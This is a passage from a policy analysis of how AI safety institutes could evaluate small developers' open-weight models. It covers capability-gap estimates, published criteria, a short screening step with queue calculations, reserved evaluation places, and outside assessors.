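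Several organisations estimated in 2026 how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one capability index and measures how long the best open models take to match a closed model's score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a longer gap on Epoch's separate index for hacking. Mozilla, which advocates for open models, used data on the length of task that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), compared models' scores on 3 December with the dates when publicly available closed models first reached them.

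| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task completed, data to 1 September | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open model | 93 days |
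| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, best American open model | 177 days |

The best open models are therefore about three to seven months behind. Epoch AI earlier estimated the average gap in general ability at three months, so the gap has not clearly narrowed. The true gap may be longer than the table suggests because, as Raschka noted, companies may reach a score privately before they release anything.

None of these estimates is about small developers. Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon can all afford far more computing power than a university lab. Mozilla's figures suggest that models anyone can run cheaply are much further behind. In its report, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on one index. But on its hardware chart, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor was 23 points below.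 The university lab's model, with 7 billion parameters, would fall in the single-processor group.

The claim that small models matter less therefore holds up fairly well for general ability. But most of the estimates cover general ability or hacking, and UK AISI warned against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other capabilities. A specialised virology model, for example, could still outperform every downloadable model in virology.

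Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla described it as open but said most people who have it can't run it. A small model could therefore appeal to an attacker who wants to work privately on one machine, even if it contains slightly less dangerous knowledge than a larger one. Testers should compare a small model with others that run on similar hardware, as well as with the best open model of any size.

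Training compute is also a poor guide. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is more than 11 times as high. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150. An institute that chose models mainly by compute could easily have passed over Kimi K2.5. The university lab's model used about 45 times less compute than Kimi K2.5, so it is probably weak overall, but the lab's biology scores would indicate the danger far better than the model's training compute.

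### Publishing the criteria

The easiest reform would be for each institute to publish which models it will test, whom to contact and when to expect an answer. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed something similar for a different part of the US system. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu recommends that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. NIST would consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the criteria would depend on each organisation's function.

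Criteria for testing could work the same way. An institute might accept any model that its developer plans to publish and that beats the best downloadable models on a named biology test. The university lab could then find out in a day or two whether to apply. The criteria would probably take a few weeks of staff time to write and need regular updates as open models improve.

Some developers would try to game a published qualifying test. A startup that wanted the prestige of a government evaluation could train its model on the public questions until it qualified. Developers have less reason to score low on purpose to avoid evaluation, because it is voluntary.

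Higher demand would be a bigger problem, because publishing criteria doesn't add testers. In the queue example, three more requests a year from small developers raised their average wait from 7.5 months to nearly three years. If an institute only published criteria, small developers could easily end up waiting longer than they do now.

### A short screen before any full test

A screen would deal with that demand. The developer would send the institute its model's weights, including those of a version with reduced safeguards. The institute would run automated tests of the model's abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking, and compare the results with those of the best downloadable models. A model that was clearly behind those models in every subject would need no further testing, and any other model would join the queue for a full test.

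The light tests that the UK AI Security Institute described in 2024 would suit this purpose, and the computing is cheap. The institute estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Even ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost less than $500. Most of the money would go to the staff who prepare the model, check the results and write to the developer.

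In the queue example, the team can complete 24 tests a year and receives 16 requests from large companies, which go first, and four from small developers. If a separate group ran the screens and cleared three of every four small-developer requests, the team's load would fall from 20 full tests a year to 17.

R = 17 / 24² = 0.0295 years

average wait for small developers = 0.0295 / ((1 − 16/24) × (1 − 17/24)) = 0.304 years

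The table shows the average wait for a full test under different assumptions. The wait for small and academic developers falls from 7.5 months to about 3.6, and the wait for large companies falls slightly, from 1.25 months to 1.06.

| Small-developer requests a year | No screen | Screen clears half | Screen clears three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.6 months |
| 20 | Queue keeps growing | Queue keeps growing | 10.5 months |

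With four requests a year, a screen that clears three-quarters of them instead of half saves less than a month. An institute with few applicants can therefore be cautious and send every borderline model for a full test. An institute with 20 requests a year can't do this, because its queue will keep growing unless the screen clears most of them.

The gain also depends on having separate staff run the screens. If the main team ran them in the same low-priority queue, and each screen took about a week, small developers would wait about 5.4 months for one. Any developer that then needed a full test would have to wait again.

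The main risk is that the screen clears a dangerous model. The AI Security Institute said its light tests had low accuracy and might not reveal a model's most advanced abilities. It did not say how often these tests would miss something that a longer test would find.

If a dangerous model passed the screen and its developer published it, the harm could continue as long as anyone kept a copy. Defenders would also lose time to prepare. UK AISI pointed out that the gap between closed and open models gives network defenders a few months to use the best closed systems before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. A small open model that was ahead of all others in a dangerous field would not give them this time. Without the reassuring result, the developer might also have held the model back. No one can credibly estimate the total harm, which would include many deaths if the model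 helped someone start an epidemic.

The number of models screened also matters. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 100 small developers' models is dangerous and the screen misses one in five of those. The screen would miss a dangerous model about once in 125 years if it handled four requests a year, but two a year if it handled 1,000 fine-tuned models annually. Without a screen, most of those developers would publish untested models, so an imperfect screen can still prevent harm. But the institute should tell developers that it has "not selected" their model for full testing, and avoid calling it "cleared" or "safe".

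### Reserved places

An institute could also reserve some evaluations for small developers. A CAISI evaluation costs roughly $420,000, so four a year would cost about $1.7 million, or a sixth of the center's budget.

The simplest version would put small developers ahead of large companies. Without a screen, small developers' average wait in the queue example would fall from 7.5 months to about two weeks, while large companies' average wait would rise from 1.25 months to three. A large company with a launch date might release the most capable model of the season untested rather than wait while the team examined a startup's ordinary chatbot.

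Reserved places work much better with a screen. If only small developers whose models the screen flags could go to the front, one a year in the example, they would wait about 11 days on average. Large companies would wait 1.27 months, less than a day longer than if they went first and there were no screen. The difference is small because the screen removes about as much work as the reserved place adds.

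Even so, the university lab would struggle to get its report by its day-28 deadline, because a one-week screen, an 11-day wait and a two-week test would take just over 32 days. It should therefore ask for an early version of the model to be screened before training finishes. An institute could also leave some places unused, or fill them with harmless models to meet a target, so it should let large companies use any place that no flagged model needs.

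### Sharing the work between institutes

The assessment of Kimi K3 shows how quickly two institutes can work together. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results on 23 July, before the planned weight release. This was not pre-release testing in the strict sense, because people could already use the hosted version.

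They accepted a narrower test in exchange for speed. Because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, the testers ran only some of their cyber evaluations. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. The assessment did not cover biology.

Small developers could benefit if the institutes divided up requests instead of both testing the same models. Suppose each institute now gets the same four requests a year from small developers. If they split the requests, each would get two, and at CAISI's rate the average wait would fall from 7.5 months to 4.5. The institutes would need to agree on a common form and accept each other's results, which should take little effort once their tests are similar enough.

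The main weakness of assigning each model to one institute is political. If the White House repeated its 2026 request to keep new models from British testers, a small American lab assigned to the British institute could lose access to it. The two governments might also be unwilling to share their most sensitive test questions, and a developer might not want its unreleased weights in two countries. If only one institute tests each model, no one else is likely to catch that institute's mistakes.

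### Outside assessors

More testers could come from outside the institutes. Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes using federally funded research and development centers, which universities, nonprofits and companies run for government agencies under long-term arrangements. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counted 42 of them, sponsored by 12 agencies, though the number may have changed since. It listed recruiting and keeping technical experts among their presumed advantages, which matters because CAISI struggles to match private salaries.

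Under Liu's plan, the Department of Defense would appoint some of these centers as third-party assessors for the White House framework. She names centers run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, which already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when authorising cloud services under the federal FedRAMP programme. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centers already work under defence contracts.

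Her main aim is to provide a check on the NSA, which both sets the framework's standard and decides which models meet it. The plan would help small developers only if an agency also paid the centers to test those developers' models. The centers' agreements restrict outside work, which keeps the centers independent of AI companies but probably also prevents a university lab from hiring one. The centers could also become overloaded with models from the largest companies, as CAISI could.

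The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new laboratory at the Department of Commerce that would evaluate models, develop benchmarks and recruit from the same pool as industry. It could screen small developers' models without taking staff from CAISI. But it would need funding, premises and staff with security clearances, so it would probably take years to help anyone.

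In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh describe a clearinghouse that would use private auditors. A federal body would accredit the auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job so that developers could not choose a lenient one. This would suit a startup that can pay, but a volunteer group would need a reduced fee or a subsidy from larger members. Because joining is optional, large companies could leave if the subsidy became expensive. Private auditors would lack classified information, so they would be better suited to running the first screen than to replacing the full test.
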